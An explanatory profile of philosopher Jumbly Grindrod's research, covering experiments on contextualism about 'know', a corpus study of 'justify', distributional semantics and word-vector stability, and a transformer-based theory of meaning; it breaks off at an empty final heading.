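# Jumbly Grindrod, philosopher of language at the University of Reading

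## Career at Reading and early work on the word "know"

Jumbly Grindrod is a philosopher of language and Lecturer in Philosophy at the University of Reading. Most of his current work is about large language models (LLMs) and what they show about linguistic meaning. LLMs are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn by predicting missing or next words in very large amounts of text. Grindrod came to this question from epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and much of his early work is about the verb "know".

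The University of Reading's profile page *Jumbly Grindrod* also lists him as Undergraduate Admissions Tutor and Director of the Mind and Language Centre. He is currently on research leave. Since February 2026 he has been principal investigator of a two-year project, "Large Language Models as Philosophical Inquiry", funded by the UK's Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC). The profile does not give the project's aims, budget or staff. The best guide to its aims is probably the university's *Spotlight on* interview of February 2025, in which Grindrod said he hoped to develop a general method for investigating philosophical questions by exploring how large language models behave.

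He completed his doctorate at Reading in 2017. His earliest publication listed on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, is a 2015 book review. Papers from 2019 and 2020 list Reading as his affiliation, and a January 2023 post on the university's *Philosophy* blog page lists him as a Lecturer. The university's public pages do not show when he became a lecturer, who supervised his thesis or what earlier degrees he holds.

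Grindrod mostly writes alone. Of his sixteen items from 2017 to 2025 in the University of Reading's *Browse by Creator* catalogue, three have co-authors. He wrote two of these with Nat Hansen, an Associate Professor in the same department. The first, also with the philosopher James Andow, reports an experiment on "know". The second, also with J.D. Porter of the University of Pennsylvania, is about word meaning in LLMs. Andow was at Reading when the experiment paper was drafted and at the University of East Anglia by the final version. The third joint paper is with Emma Borg, who joined the Reading department in 1998 and, according to the university's *People* page, defends "minimal semantics". This is the view that a sentence has a thin literal meaning that stays much the same from context to context. Grindrod credits another Reading colleague, Sylvia Jaworska, with introducing him to corpus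 linguistics, the study of language through large searchable collections of texts.

### Context and the verb "know"

Philosophers of language study how words and sentences get their meanings and how speakers use them to communicate. Grindrod told the University of Reading that the field interests him because linguistic meaning is puzzling in itself and because some debates elsewhere in philosophy seem to depend on how people use particular words, including "know".

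His early work deals with context-sensitivity, the way a word or sentence can change its meaning between uses. The pronoun "I" is an easy case, since it refers to whoever is speaking, but colour words are less obvious. Suppose a couple's walls are white plaster painted brown. "Our walls are brown" seems true when the couple are choosing a rug, but much less true when the building's superintendent is looking for flats made of brown plaster, which gives off a poisonous gas.

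Epistemic contextualism extends this treatment to knowledge. It is the view that whether a claim that someone knows something is true depends partly on the context in which the claim is made. The standard illustration is the philosopher Keith DeRose's bank case. In the low-stakes version, little depends on when a man and his wife deposit their pay cheques, and he says that he knows the bank will be open tomorrow. In the high-stakes version, a great deal depends on it, his wife points out that the bank might be closed, and he says that he doesn't know it will be open. His evidence is the same in both. DeRose holds that both statements are true, and that they do not contradict each other because the standard for "know" is higher in the second conversation.

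Contextualists also hope to answer scepticism in this way. A sceptic who asks how you can rule out that you are dreaming may shift the conversation into a context where hardly anyone counts as "knowing" anything, but this does not make your everyday claims to knowledge false. DeRose rests the view mainly on ordinary usage, however, which leaves it open to two objections. Ordinary speakers may not judge the cases as he does, and even if they do, linguists and philosophers still need to explain how a verb could behave like this.

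In his doctoral dissertation, *Epistemic contextualism as a linguistic thesis* (2017), Grindrod presents new experimental evidence that context does affect people's judgements about "know", and then looks for a theory of language that explains the effect. One candidate is implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without literally saying it. For example, "some of the guests left" conveys that not all of them did. On this explanation, "I know the bank will be open" could still be literally true when the stakes are high but give the wrong impression. Grindrod finds no sufficient reason to reject this explanation, though he offers some evidence against it. He then examines Jonathan Schaffer and Zoltán Gendler Szabó's account, which he considers the most plausible of those that attribute the effect to the meaning of "know", but finds it unmotivated. He also finds problems in two accounts on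 which context enriches or adjusts what a speaker says, one by Anders Schoubye and Andreas Stokke and the other by Peter Ludlow.

There is an effect, then, but no good explanation of it, and Grindrod does not offer one. He argues that contextualists have never been clear about what they want to achieve, and he separates an ambitious version of the view from a modest one. The ambitious version, he argues, has a severe gap in its explanation and no promising way to fill it. Modest contextualism stays neutral on a range of linguistic questions, so it does not depend on their answers. Because it is not committed to any account of how the shift comes about, it will survive the failure of any particular mechanism, but it also explains less than DeRose wanted.

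### The third-person experiment

Around 2010, three groups of experimenters tested versions of the bank case on members of the public and found little or no effect. Grindrod, Andow and Hansen (2019), in *Third-Person Knowledge Ascriptions*, point out that these studies could easily have missed a modest effect. A 2013 experiment by Hansen and Emmanuel Chemla did find one, but it disappeared when the analysis covered only the first version of each story that a participant saw. This suggests that the effect may have depended on participants comparing versions.

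Even a clear result on the bank case would not have settled much, because a rival to contextualism, subject-sensitive invariantism (SSI), predicts the same result. According to SSI, whether a person knows something depends partly on that person's own situation, such as how much they stand to lose by being wrong, and not on the speaker's situation. In the bank case, the speaker and the person whose knowledge is in question are the same man, so the stakes rise for both at once and the case cannot be used to test one theory against the other.

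Contextualism and subject-sensitive invariantism (SSI) make different predictions when one person talks about what another knows. If the stakes rise only for the speaker, while the knower's evidence and stakes stay the same and she takes no part in the conversation, contextualists expect judgements about "she knows" to shift, and defenders of SSI expect no change. DeRose had already called such cases a "killer objection" to SSI, but he relied on his own intuitions, and nobody had tested the cases formally. The philosopher John Turri had also found that people tend to accept whatever a character says about his own knowledge, whether "I know" or "I don't know", even when nothing else in the story changes. Third-person cases can avoid this effect because no character has to report on his own knowledge.

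In one of the two knowledge stories, Kristin and her partner Alfie have seen their neighbour knock over their garbage can with his car many times. One morning they find the can on its side again, and Kristin goes to work. In the low-stakes version, a friend drops by and asks Alfie what has been annoying Kristin lately. In the high-stakes version, police investigating a kidnapping arrive and need to establish the neighbour's movements, and an officer remarks that the wind or a raccoon could have tipped the can over. Alfie then says either that Kristin knows the neighbour did it or that she doesn't know. The other story, "Sunshine", is about whether someone knows that tomorrow will be sunny.

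Each story came in four versions, combining low or high stakes with "knows" or "doesn't know". DeRose's design uses only two of these combinations, "knows" with low stakes and "doesn't know" with high stakes, so it can't show whether a difference comes from the context or the wording. Participants rated each statement on a sliding scale from 0 (false) to 100 (true). They also judged the brown-walls story, as a benchmark for a strong effect of context, and a control story, as an attention check. The sixteen stories came in four shuffled blocks, each with one version of every scenario, so that the first block could serve as an experiment in which no participant had yet seen two versions of the same scenario.

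Grindrod and his co-authors recruited 557 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. After the attention checks 431 remained. A second experiment, with 402 participants, used a revised version of the neighbour story. The mean scores across all responses were these:

| Story | Statement | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | "knows" | 54.4 | 37.5 |
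| Neighbour | "doesn't know" | 61.8 | 72.2 |
| Sunshine | "knows" | 65.4 | 54.4 |
| Sunshine | "doesn't know" | 47.6 | 57.3 |
| Walls | positive | 91.3 | 60.9 |
| Walls | negative | 13.3 | 50.5 |
| Neighbour, revised | "knows" | 60.0 | 50.9 |
| Neighbour, revised | "doesn't know" | 58.0 | 64.3 |

Contextualists predict this pattern, in which higher stakes for the speaker lower the scores for "knows" and raise those for "doesn't know". All of these shifts are statistically significant. In the first experiment the shifts for "know" are small, between 0.27 and 0.46 standard deviations, compared with more than 0.7 for the walls. The pattern also held in the first block, so contrast between versions cannot fully explain it. For the neighbour story the first-block effect was much larger, with the score for "knows" falling from 71.9 to 36.8.

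That large drop could have a simpler explanation, however. In the original high-stakes version, Alfie admits that he isn't sure who knocked the can over. Kristin can only know that the neighbour did it if he did, so Alfie can hardly say she knows while he is unsure himself. Any theory of "know" would therefore predict low scores there. Grindrod and colleagues accept this point, so they ran the second experiment without the admission. The effect was smaller but still present. Among people who read the revised story first, scores for "doesn't know" still rose steeply with the stakes, from 52.9 to 75.1, while the fall in "knows", from 49.8 to 41.7, was too small to distinguish from chance.

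The Sunshine story also has a weakness. In its high-stakes version, a hospital may close, which arguably raises the stakes for everyone, including the knower, so SSI could predict the shift as well. Only the revised neighbour story avoids both complaints, and when people come to it fresh, their responses clearly support half of the prediction. The result also fits poorly with DeRose's stronger claim that people will find "knows" true when little is at stake, since a score of 49.8 is in the middle of the scale. The authors say they cannot explain some of the low-stakes scores. The experiment therefore supports contextualism over SSI, but less decisively than the phrase "crucial experiment" in the paper's subtitle suggests.

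Timothy Williamson and Jennifer Nagel have each argued that psychological bias could produce this shift in judgements without any change in what "know" means. Experiments by Ángel Pinillos favour the other theory, suggesting that people want stronger evidence before they credit someone with knowledge when that person has more to lose. Grindrod, Andow and Hansen end by noting that the two theories are logically compatible, since the truth of "Kristin knows" could depend on both Alfie's conversation and Kristin's stakes.

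### The question behind the sentence

If the content of "know" does shift with context, some feature of the context must determine how. Schaffer and Szabó, like Schoubye and Stokke, take this feature to be the "question under discussion", an idea from the linguist Craige Roberts. She holds that the people in a conversation are always trying to answer some question, spoken or unspoken. She uses this to explain, among other things, why "*Booker* ate the brownies", with the stress on the name, is a natural thing to say when the question is who ate them.

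Schaffer and Szabó apply the idea to knowledge. For "John knows that Claire stole the diamonds" to be true, John's evidence has to rule out other thieves if the question is who stole the diamonds, but rubies and emeralds if the question is what Claire stole. Schoubye and Stokke apply the idea to sentences in general, so that "Stokes is ready", said of a cricketer, can mean ready to bat or ready to bowl, depending on the question.

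Grindrod and Borg (2019), in *Questions under discussion and the semantics/pragmatics divide*, doubt that unspoken questions can play this role. The question would have to be extremely precise, since John would face a different test if it were "What did Claire steal using the glass cutters?" instead of "What did Claire steal?" Stress can't provide that precision, because speakers often use none, and in Roberts's theory it only indicates which question is under discussion. The precision would therefore have to come from the speakers' intentions. Grindrod and Borg suspect that people seldom have such exact questions in mind, but they accept that this is an empirical matter and argue only that the burden of proof lies with the other side.

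Grindrod and Borg's main worry is circularity. Without an independent way to find the unspoken question, a theorist will be tempted to choose whichever one gives the sentence its intuitive meaning, which is what the question was supposed to explain. They concede that a robust account of how listeners recover the question would answer this objection, but they have a "hunch" that none is coming. They think Roberts's original theory may well explain stress and the way conversations progress, and the paper does not argue against it.

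### From the word to knowledge itself

It is not obvious what an epistemologist would learn about knowledge from a satisfactory theory of the verb "know". Grindrod (2020), in *The dizzying turn of epistemic contextualism*, complains that participants in the debate have left this unclear. He sets out what he calls the default view, that an account of when "S knows p" is true entails an account of when S knows p, and vice versa.

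Few people in the debate endorse the default view explicitly. DeRose grants that contextualism is strictly a thesis in the philosophy of language. Yet the debate often seems to assume it. SSI, in the hands of Jason Stanley, is a claim about knowledge, and it can compete with a claim about the word "know" only if facts about the one carry over to the other. (The 2019 experiment needs the same bridge, since it uses judgements about sentences to test SSI.)

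If "know" means the same in every context, there is a short argument for the default view:

1. "S knows p" is true if and only if S knows p.
2. "S knows p" is true if and only if α, where α stands for the conditions that the theory of the word supplies.
3. Therefore S knows p if and only if α.

The first premise is an instance of a schema that the logician Alfred Tarski made central to the theory of truth, and hardly anyone would dispute it for a word with a fixed meaning. But contextualists cannot use it, because if they are right, the schema can fail for sentences containing "know". It fails in the same way for "'I am hungry' is true if and only if I am hungry" when you say the quoted sentence and I say the rest.

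Grindrod tries to repair the argument for them by positing many knowledge relations, one for each kind of context. Kₙ is the set of pairs of a person and a proposition that stand in the relation belonging to context cₙ. The first premise then becomes: (S, p) ∈ Kₙ if and only if "S knows p" is true in cₙ. The rest of the argument works as before. But Tarski's schema does not support the new premise, which Grindrod admits only restates the default view.

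Grindrod's "Epistemic Standards and Value" (2022; abstract on PhilPeople) discusses a problem that context-dependence also raises for the idea that knowledge is valuable. If knowledge is more valuable than mere true belief, and the standard for knowing varies with context, then it seems we should always keep the standard as low as possible so that more of our true beliefs qualify, which looks like bad intellectual conduct.

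In the 2020 paper, Grindrod argues that contextualists and their opponents face a problem whether they accept or reject the default view. Those who accept it have to explain why semanticists and epistemologists work so differently, since semanticists attend to syntax and epistemologists to the value of knowledge. He suggests that a correct theory of the word "know" might state true conditions for knowledge but leave philosophers to investigate the notions used in those conditions. Those who reject the default view risk making the study of "know" irrelevant to epistemology. Grindrod suggests they could follow the Oxford philosopher J.L. Austin, who thought ordinary language was the first word on a philosophical question but not the last. On this approach, facts about when "S knows p" is true would count as evidence about knowledge, but strong enough philosophical reasons could override them.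 Grindrod sketches the approach only briefly and does not say how strong the reasons would have to be.

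## From corpus research to distributional semantics

Grindrod came to computational work through Stephen Clark's chapter "Vector Space Models of Lexical Meaning", which he told the University of Reading had shown him how differently computational linguists treat meaning. Philosophers of language tend to ask what a word refers to or what would make a sentence true. Vector space models instead represent a word by a list of numbers that a computer calculates from texts. Grindrod had no formal training in digital methods. He learned corpus methods from Jaworska, went to a digital humanities summer school in Oxford, and still describes himself as "pretty poor at coding". He says that because the work is so slow for a newcomer, he has held off until he was sure there was a question worth answering.

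### Beliefs formed on the output of algorithms

Machine learning first appears in Grindrod's published work as a topic in epistemology. *Computational Beliefs* (2019) discusses beliefs that people form based on the output of a machine-learning algorithm. For example, a driver learns of a traffic jam from Google Maps, or a traveller looks up "Dummkopf" in Google Translate after a train conductor has called him one. Grindrod excludes beliefs formed from web pages found through a search engine, because people usually write those pages.

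Grindrod argues that computational beliefs can be justified and true without any special kind of justification, but that they raise a new problem about responsibility. An app can't testify, he argues, because it has no beliefs and no intention to communicate. It is an instrument, like a thermometer, and you need some reason to think an instrument is reliable before you are justified in believing what it shows. If an app of unknown origin appears on a philosopher's phone and reports that someone in California has read his paper and was not impressed, he doesn't yet have a reason to believe it.

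The problem about responsibility comes from how these algorithms work. A neural network can have millions of connection weights, and often nobody can follow how it reached a particular output. The user did not do the reasoning, so he deserves no blame for its errors or credit for its successes, and the app cannot take the blame because it is not an agent. Grindrod argues that computational beliefs therefore give rise to "epistemic responsibility gaps". He was writing before chatbots were in common use. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, addresses a similar question about conversational systems and also rejects the comparison with testimony.

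### How people use "justify"

Grindrod's first corpus study also began in epistemology. Many epistemologists, including Alvin Goldman, hold that people have an ordinary notion of justified belief and that a theory of justification should capture it. In *Justification* (2022), Grindrod calls this the "folk justification approach" and compares it with records of how people use the word. The study had a precedent at Reading, where Hansen, Porter and Francis had used corpora in *A Corpus Study of "Know"* to investigate philosophers' claims about how often people use "know" in various ways.

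Grindrod used three corpora. The Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA) has over a billion words from 1990 to 2019, balanced across eight genres. The British National Corpus (BNC) is older and has only 100 million words, but it has detailed information about each text. EnTenTen20 has about 40 billion words from the web.

Grindrod first looked at how often "justify" occurs, and where. In COCA, the verb "know" in all its forms is the 39th most frequent word, with 2,781 occurrences per million words. "Justify" is 2,643rd, with about 30. Grindrod points out that this proves little by itself, since "juice" and "aunt" are about as rare. The genres are more informative. "Know" is most frequent in film and television and in speech, while "justify" is most frequent in blogs, academic writing and web pages. In the BNC, "justify" occurs 49.6 times per million words in academic prose and 3.5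 times in conversation, and its frequency rises with the difficulty of the text.

He then looked at what people talk about justifying. He ranked words by LogDice, a score with a maximum of 14 that measures how strongly two words go together, because raw counts would put "it" at the top only for being common everywhere. One extra point means that a pair occurs together twice as often. Among the objects of the verb "justify" in EnTenTen20, "existence" scores highest at 7.86, "action" scores 7.43, and "belief" comes tenth with 6.70. Grindrod counts 15 of the top twenty as related to actions, including "invasion", "expense" and "refusal". For the adjective "justified", half of the top twenty nouns are words for emotions, such as "anger" and "resentment".

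"Belief" is on both lists, however, so he read a random sample of 300 examples for each to see what kinds of discussion they came from. Where "belief" was the object of "justify", 123 examples (41%) were clearly philosophical and another 61 were religious. For the phrase "justified belief", 273 (91%) were clearly philosophical. He concludes that people almost never call beliefs "justified" outside philosophy. His conclusion about the verb is weaker, because people also justify claims and conclusions, and a good number of the examples come from outside philosophy. He finds that talk of justification is mostly about something other than belief.

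These searches cover only the verb's objects and the nouns the adjective modifies, so they miss sentences like "she was justified in thinking that he had left". An ordinary speaker would arguably describe a justified belief this way, so counting such sentences could weaken the conclusion about the adjective. It would matter less for the finding that "justify" is a formal word.

The formality of the word is what creates the challenge, because three claims now fit badly together:

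1. Epistemic justification matters across a wide range of everyday situations.
2. People use "justify" mainly in formal contexts.
3. "Justify" is the main word for epistemic justification.

Grindrod thinks defenders of the folk approach should give up the third claim, but they then have to say how ordinary people do talk about justification. If people do it with "know", justification becomes one aspect of knowledge, with no separate basis in ordinary practice. "Warrant" and "rational" are even rarer than "justify". "Reason" and "evidence" are more promising, but you can have some evidence for a belief without having enough, and everyday talk may not set a threshold for how much is enough. People may use several standards, in which case philosophers who ask whether a belief in some imagined case is "justified" are treating several questions as one.

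Grindrod calls this a challenge, not an objection, and expects more corpus work to help answer it. It is more damaging to philosophers who draw conclusions about justified belief from the grammar of "justified", as John Hawthorne and Artūrs Logins do. An alternative to using a corpus is to ask people directly whether a character's belief is justified, but Dario Mortini argues in *Epistemic Justification and the Folk Conceptual Gap* that existing studies of this kind rest on three untenable assumptions. The "justify" study won Grindrod the University of Reading's 2023 Research Output Prize in the Heritage & Creativity theme, and the university called it "highly original" in its announcement, *Research Output Prize 2023* (2023).

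### From counts to word vectors

The study relies on a weak form of the distributional hypothesis, which goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris. In 1954 Harris wrote that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". A word's distribution is the pattern of its occurrences across a corpus. According to the weak form, this pattern is evidence about what the word means, while the strong form says that it captures the meaning completely. Grindrod needs only the weak form for "justify", but says that something like the strong form underlies distributional semantics, which models word meanings as vectors.

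The simplest kind of model needs only counting. You choose a corpus and decide how near two words must be to count as occurring together, for instance within ten words of each other. Then you count how often each word occurs near each of the others. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | "bark" | "purr" | "feed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| puppy | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| cat | 0 | 8 | 6 |

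Each row is a word vector, and its numbers place the word at a point in a space with three dimensions. A real model of this kind has one dimension for every word in the vocabulary. The usual way to compare two vectors u and v is by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

To get the top line, you multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. For "dog" and "puppy" this gives 8×4 + 0×0 + 6×3 = 50. The length |u| of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 10 for "dog" and 5 for "puppy". The cosine is therefore 50 / (10 × 5) = 1, the highest possible value. For "dog" and "cat", the top line is 6×6 = 36 and both lengths are 10, so the cosine is 0.36.

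"Puppy" is only half as frequent as "dog" in this example, but their cosine is 1 because the proportions are the same. That doesn't make them synonyms, since the model has only three columns and none of them separates a young dog from an old one. The similarity between "dog" and "cat" comes entirely from the "feed" column, so which words come out as similar depends partly on the choices of whoever builds the model.

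In practice, researchers usually adjust the raw counts, since words like "the" and "to" occur near almost any other word. They may also compress the vectors into fewer dimensions, which no longer correspond to particular words.

Since about 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced Word2vec, researchers have commonly trained a neural network to produce the vectors instead. In one version of Word2vec, the network learns to predict a missing word from the words on either side of it. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, describe a network with 10,000 input units (one for each word in the vocabulary), a hidden layer of 300 units, and 10,000 output units. Every input unit has a weighted connection to every hidden unit. The weights start random, and training adjusts them to improve the predictions. After training, the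 300 weights from a word's input unit to the hidden layer serve as its vector. Words that help to predict the same neighbours tend to get similar weights, so "dog" and "puppy" should again end up close together, even without a table of counts.

### Is this a theory of meaning?

*Distributional theories of meaning* (Grindrod 2023) explains how distributional models work and reviews the reasons for and against treating them as a theory of meaning. Treating them this way is the strong reading of the distributional hypothesis, and it is much harder to defend than using corpora as evidence.

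One advantage of the method is that it works on a very large scale. Grindrod explains in a blog post that a computer can calculate the vectors from plain text alone, and that this partly accounts for the success of LLMs. The vectors also match a good deal of human behaviour. Boleda (2026) notes in *Distributional Semantics* that they reproduce people's judgements that "cord" is similar to "string" but not to "smile", as well as the finding that people respond faster to "doctor" when they have just read "hospital". This suggests that people may learn a significant part of what they know about word meaning from the contexts in which words appear.

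A standard objection is that the models lack grounding. They relate words only to other words, whereas the word "cat" is also connected to actual cats. Newer models also learn from images, but Boleda regards the problem as unresolved. Another objection is that traditional models give each word a single vector, so "mouse" has the same vector whether it means the animal or the computer device. Transformers, the design behind today's LLMs, have largely overcome this problem.

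The hardest objection for the strong reading is probably that it gets the explanation backwards. Perhaps "dog" and "puppy" occur in similar sentences because they have similar meanings. Boleda, who is sympathetic to the approach, describes meaning as the cause and distribution as the effect. The vectors would then be a way, possibly a very good one, of working out meanings from texts, but they would not provide a theory of what meaning is. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raise a related doubt, that the models may only simulate phenomena connected with meaning. Grindrod and colleagues accept that a complete defence would have to deal with both doubts, but they set them aside to concentrate on a different objection.

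### Holism and the instability objection

If a word's vector depends on its relations to all the other words, distributional semantics is a form of holism about meaning. Philosophers have long objected that holism makes meaning unstable, since a change to any word would change all the rest. Grindrod gives the example of "Brexit", which entered English around 2014. Its arrival may have affected the meaning of "Europe", but it does not seem to have affected the meaning of "kettle".

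Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed the objection hardest. Its most worrying consequence is for communication. No two people have exactly the same vocabulary or use every word in the same way, so if meanings depend on the whole system, no two people ever mean the same thing by a word. It is then hard to see how people understand each other.

A natural reply for the holist is that speaker and hearer need only similar meanings. Fodor and Lepore answer that any two things are similar in some respect, so the holist has to say which respect counts. For a space of meanings, this requires explaining why the dimensions stand for certain properties, such as blueness and height, and not others. Grindrod and colleagues reply that the dimensions of a distributional model do not stand for such properties. In a count model they stand for occurrence near other words, and in a neural network they usually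 have no interpretation. The number of dimensions is a practical matter that researchers can settle by testing how well the model performs.

Fodor and Lepore also point out that distances within one space don't determine how to compare it with another. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen answer this by treating meaning as "differential", so that a word's relations to other words matter, above all to its nearest neighbours, rather than its exact coordinates. Rotating a whole vector space doesn't affect any of the similarities between words, just as turning a map on a table moves every town but leaves Reading closer to Oxford than to Leeds. You can also compare a word's neighbours in two spaces that have different numbers of dimensions. Historical linguists already do something like this. When William Hamilton and colleagues built vector spaces for different periods, they checked them partly by whether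 the neighbours of "awful" reflected its known shift from "awe-inspiring" to "very bad".

### Testing how stable the vectors are

The differential view would not help much if a word's nearest neighbours changed completely whenever a model was given new text. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen therefore built models, added text to the corpora, and compared each word's neighbours before and after.

Their small corpus was Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words but only 5,317 different ones. They built a count model with a window of ten words on each side, then added Ernest Hemingway's story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", which is just under 1,500 words long. For the larger test they trained Word2vec on 372,194 random Wikipedia articles, about 143 million words. They then trained it on the same articles plus the whole *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, which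 added about 21 million words, or 15%. They printed results for four words:

| Original corpus | Added text | Word | Uses in original | Uses in added text | Nearest neighbours afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | Hemingway | "know" | 1,405 | 3 | same nine, in the same order |
| Stein | Hemingway | "glass" | 2 | 5 | nine new ones |
| Wikipedia | Encyclopedia | "can" | not given | not given | same ten, last two swapped |
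| Wikipedia | Encyclopedia | "atomism" | 9 | 662 | seven of ten kept |

Even the three uses of "know" in Hemingway's story changed all of the word's cosine similarities with other words, but only slightly. Its similarity to "understand" went from 0.95231 to 0.95284. The neighbours of "glass" changed from words like "chandeliers" and "prisms" to "saucer", "waiter" and "table", which fit the story's café setting. Grindrod and colleagues conclude that words used frequently and consistently resist change, and that the remaining instability is useful because it reflects real shifts in how people use a word.

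The result for "atomism" is a little odd, because most of its neighbours stayed the same even though its uses increased more than seventyfold. That may be evidence that the model is stable, but it is weaker evidence that the model responds to real changes in use. The small model is also crude. The second-nearest neighbour of "know" is "it", ahead of "see" and "think", presumably because "know" and "it" are both so common in Stein's prose.

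Four words can illustrate the idea but can't establish a general pattern. The authors give no figure for the vocabulary as a whole, so the test can't confirm the claim in their abstract that resistance to change is "roughly proportional" to frequent and consistent use. Some of the change may also be due to chance, because Word2vec starts from random weights and two runs on the same corpus give different vectors. The authors acknowledge this but don't report how much the neighbours vary between runs, so we can't tell how much of the change for "atomism" came from the encyclopedia.

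A more serious limitation is that the test does not closely match communication between speakers, which was the reason for worrying about instability. Two speakers learn their language from different conversations and books, whereas the second corpus in the test always contains the whole of the first. The first corpus makes up about 87% of the second in the Wikipedia case and over 99% in the Stein case, so some stability is to be expected. Models trained on entirely separate texts would be a closer match for two speakers, and if they still agreed on the neighbours of most words, that would be much stronger evidence against the objection. Even then, stability would not show that the vectors are meanings.

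The test also leaves open how similar two people's meanings have to be for communication to succeed. Grindrod and his co-authors offer two answers. One is that success comes in degrees and that people speak of failure only when they notice it. For example, you ask whether I like peas, I say yes, and I discover at dinner that you meant marrowfat peas, which I don't like. The other is that there may be a threshold, which researchers would have to find by observing when people complain of misunderstanding. Both answers rely on people noticing misunderstandings, but two people can misunderstand each other for years without finding out.

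The paper is the third chapter of *Communicating with AI* (2026), an open-access Oxford University Press volume edited by Herman Cappelen and Rachel Sterken. A bookseller lists the approximate publication date as 29 September 2026, but it is unclear whether the book came out then. PhilPeople lists the chapter as forthcoming.

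## What language models can teach about language

Grindrod's recent papers use LLMs as evidence about language. He looks at how LLMs process words, works out which theory of meaning would fit that process, and compares that theory with the ones philosophers already hold. He claims less for LLMs than Marco Baroni and Steven Piantadosi, who have each argued that LLMs are themselves theories of language. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) deals with a separate question, whether LLMs use words meaningfully.

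### How a transformer adjusts a word

Like Word2vec, a transformer has one fixed vector for each word, called a token embedding. It then adjusts this vector to fit the surrounding text, producing a contextualised embedding. In *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, Grindrod (2026) focuses on self-attention, the step that brings in the context.

In self-attention, a word's new vector is a weighted sum of its own vector and the vectors around it. The weights come from dot products, the top line of the cosine formula. Here is an invented example with two-number vectors:

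bank = (1, 1), river = (2, 0), money = (0, 2)

Suppose the whole text is "river bank". The dot product of "bank" with itself is 1×1 + 1×1 = 2, and its dot product with "river" is 1×2 + 1×0 = 2. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The scores are equal, so each weight is a half, and the new vector for "bank" is:

½ × (1, 1) + ½ × (2, 0) = (1.5, 0.5)

When "bank" appears beside "money", the weights are again equal and its vector becomes (0.5, 1.5). The original vector was equally close to "river" and "money", with a cosine of 0.71 for each. When "bank" appears beside "river", its vector's cosine with "river" rises to 0.95 and its cosine with "money" falls to 0.32.

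This example leaves out everything the network learns. A real transformer first applies three learned transformations to each vector to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot products between one word's query and the other words' keys set the weights, and the weighted sum uses the values. One set of transformations, called an attention head, might link pronouns to nouns, while another links verbs to subjects. BERT-base, a widely studied Google model, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96 in each of its 96 layers.

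### The transformer theory

Grindrod assumes that LLMs interpret the sentences in their input and that the contextualised embeddings hold the interpretation. He uses the name "transformer theory" for the theory of meaning that would match this machinery. According to this theory, each word has a standing meaning, and context changes it whenever someone uses the word. Nothing in the standing meaning limits which parts of the context matter or what they can change.

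Contextualism about "know" concerns one verb, but the contextualists in this debate think the meaning of any sentence can shift with context in the same way. "The Netherlands is flat" is true in a conversation about countries and false when someone needs a surface as flat as a snooker table. Their opponents accept that speakers can convey different things with the sentence, but disagree about how this happens and whether it affects the sentence's literal meaning.

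| View | Does a word have a standing meaning? | When does context change what the word contributes? |
|---|---|---|
| Indexicalism | Yes | Only when the word, or a hidden element in the sentence, calls for it |
| Semantic minimalism | Yes, and each sentence has a literal meaning too | Often in what speakers communicate, but rarely in the literal meaning |
| Contextualism | Yes | Often, even when nothing in the sentence calls for it |
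| Radical contextualism | Yes, but it can never itself be part of what someone says | Always |
| Eliminativism | No | Always, since hearers rely on memory and general knowledge |
| Transformer theory | Yes, and it is the same kind of thing as a meaning in context | Effectively always |

The transformer theory is a form of contextualism, because self-attention changes every vector, not just those of words like "I". But Grindrod argues that it is not a radical form. Radical contextualists think standing meanings are the wrong kind of thing to be part of what a speaker says, whereas token embeddings and contextualised embeddings are both lists of numbers of the same length.

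The shared length is weak evidence, because a transformer adds each layer's output to its input, which requires the two to have the same length whatever they represent. Grindrod anticipates the objection that token embeddings might still represent meaning poorly, and he has better evidence against it. In a version of BERT, the nearest neighbours of the token embedding for "horse" include "horses" (similarity 0.68), "dog" (0.43) and "cattle" (0.38), and "bike" is almost as close (0.35). Suganami and Shinnou also found that they could use Word2vec vectors as a transformer's token embeddings without making it less accurate at classifying documents.

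Standing word meanings bring the theory closer to minimalism, but minimalists also want each sentence to have a fixed meaning, which is hard to find in a transformer. Grindrod points out that the vectors for "Birds fly" change if the previous sentence is "London is the capital of England". He accepts that a fixed sentence meaning may still be hidden in the embeddings.

This example also counts against his own conclusion. "Birds fly" surely means the same with or without the sentence about London, so a change in a word's vector is not always a change in its meaning. Contextualised embeddings also carry information about grammar and the rest of the text. To show that context always changes meaning, Grindrod would need a way to separate changes in meaning from these other changes, and he doesn't have one yet.

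### One word, several senses

Polysemy raises a similar question about how speakers store a word's meanings. "Book", for example, can mean a physical object or the story it contains. One approach is to list the senses, as a dictionary does. This treats "book" like "bank", whose two meanings are unrelated, although speakers notice the difference and experiments show that people process the two kinds of word differently. A list also doesn't easily account for the new senses that speakers keep producing.

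Core representation theorists think that each polysemous word has one central meaning, which context modifies. They disagree about whether this meaning is too thin to be a sense by itself, too rich, or already a usable sense. On the meaning continuity approach, a polysemous word covers a region of a continuous space and every point in the region is a possible reading, so the approach doesn't need a central meaning.

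Grindrod argues that the transformer theory combines the last two approaches. The token embedding is the core, and the contextualised embeddings spread out around it in a continuous space. Nair and colleagues found that the distance between two senses in BERT correlates with people's judgements of how closely related the senses are, which is some evidence that the distances are meaningful. Grindrod leaves open whether the core is too thin, too rich or neither.

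He also finds it surprising that the theory treats unrelated meanings in the same way. In BERT, the neighbours of "rock" include "stone" and "boulder" but also "pop" and "punk", so the word's core meaning seems to lie, strangely, between geology and music. The vector may record that the word is ambiguous. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise ambiguous words from their vectors alone, but they used static vectors like Word2vec's. Nobody had shown the same for a transformer's token embeddings when Grindrod was writing.

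### From the machine to the speaker

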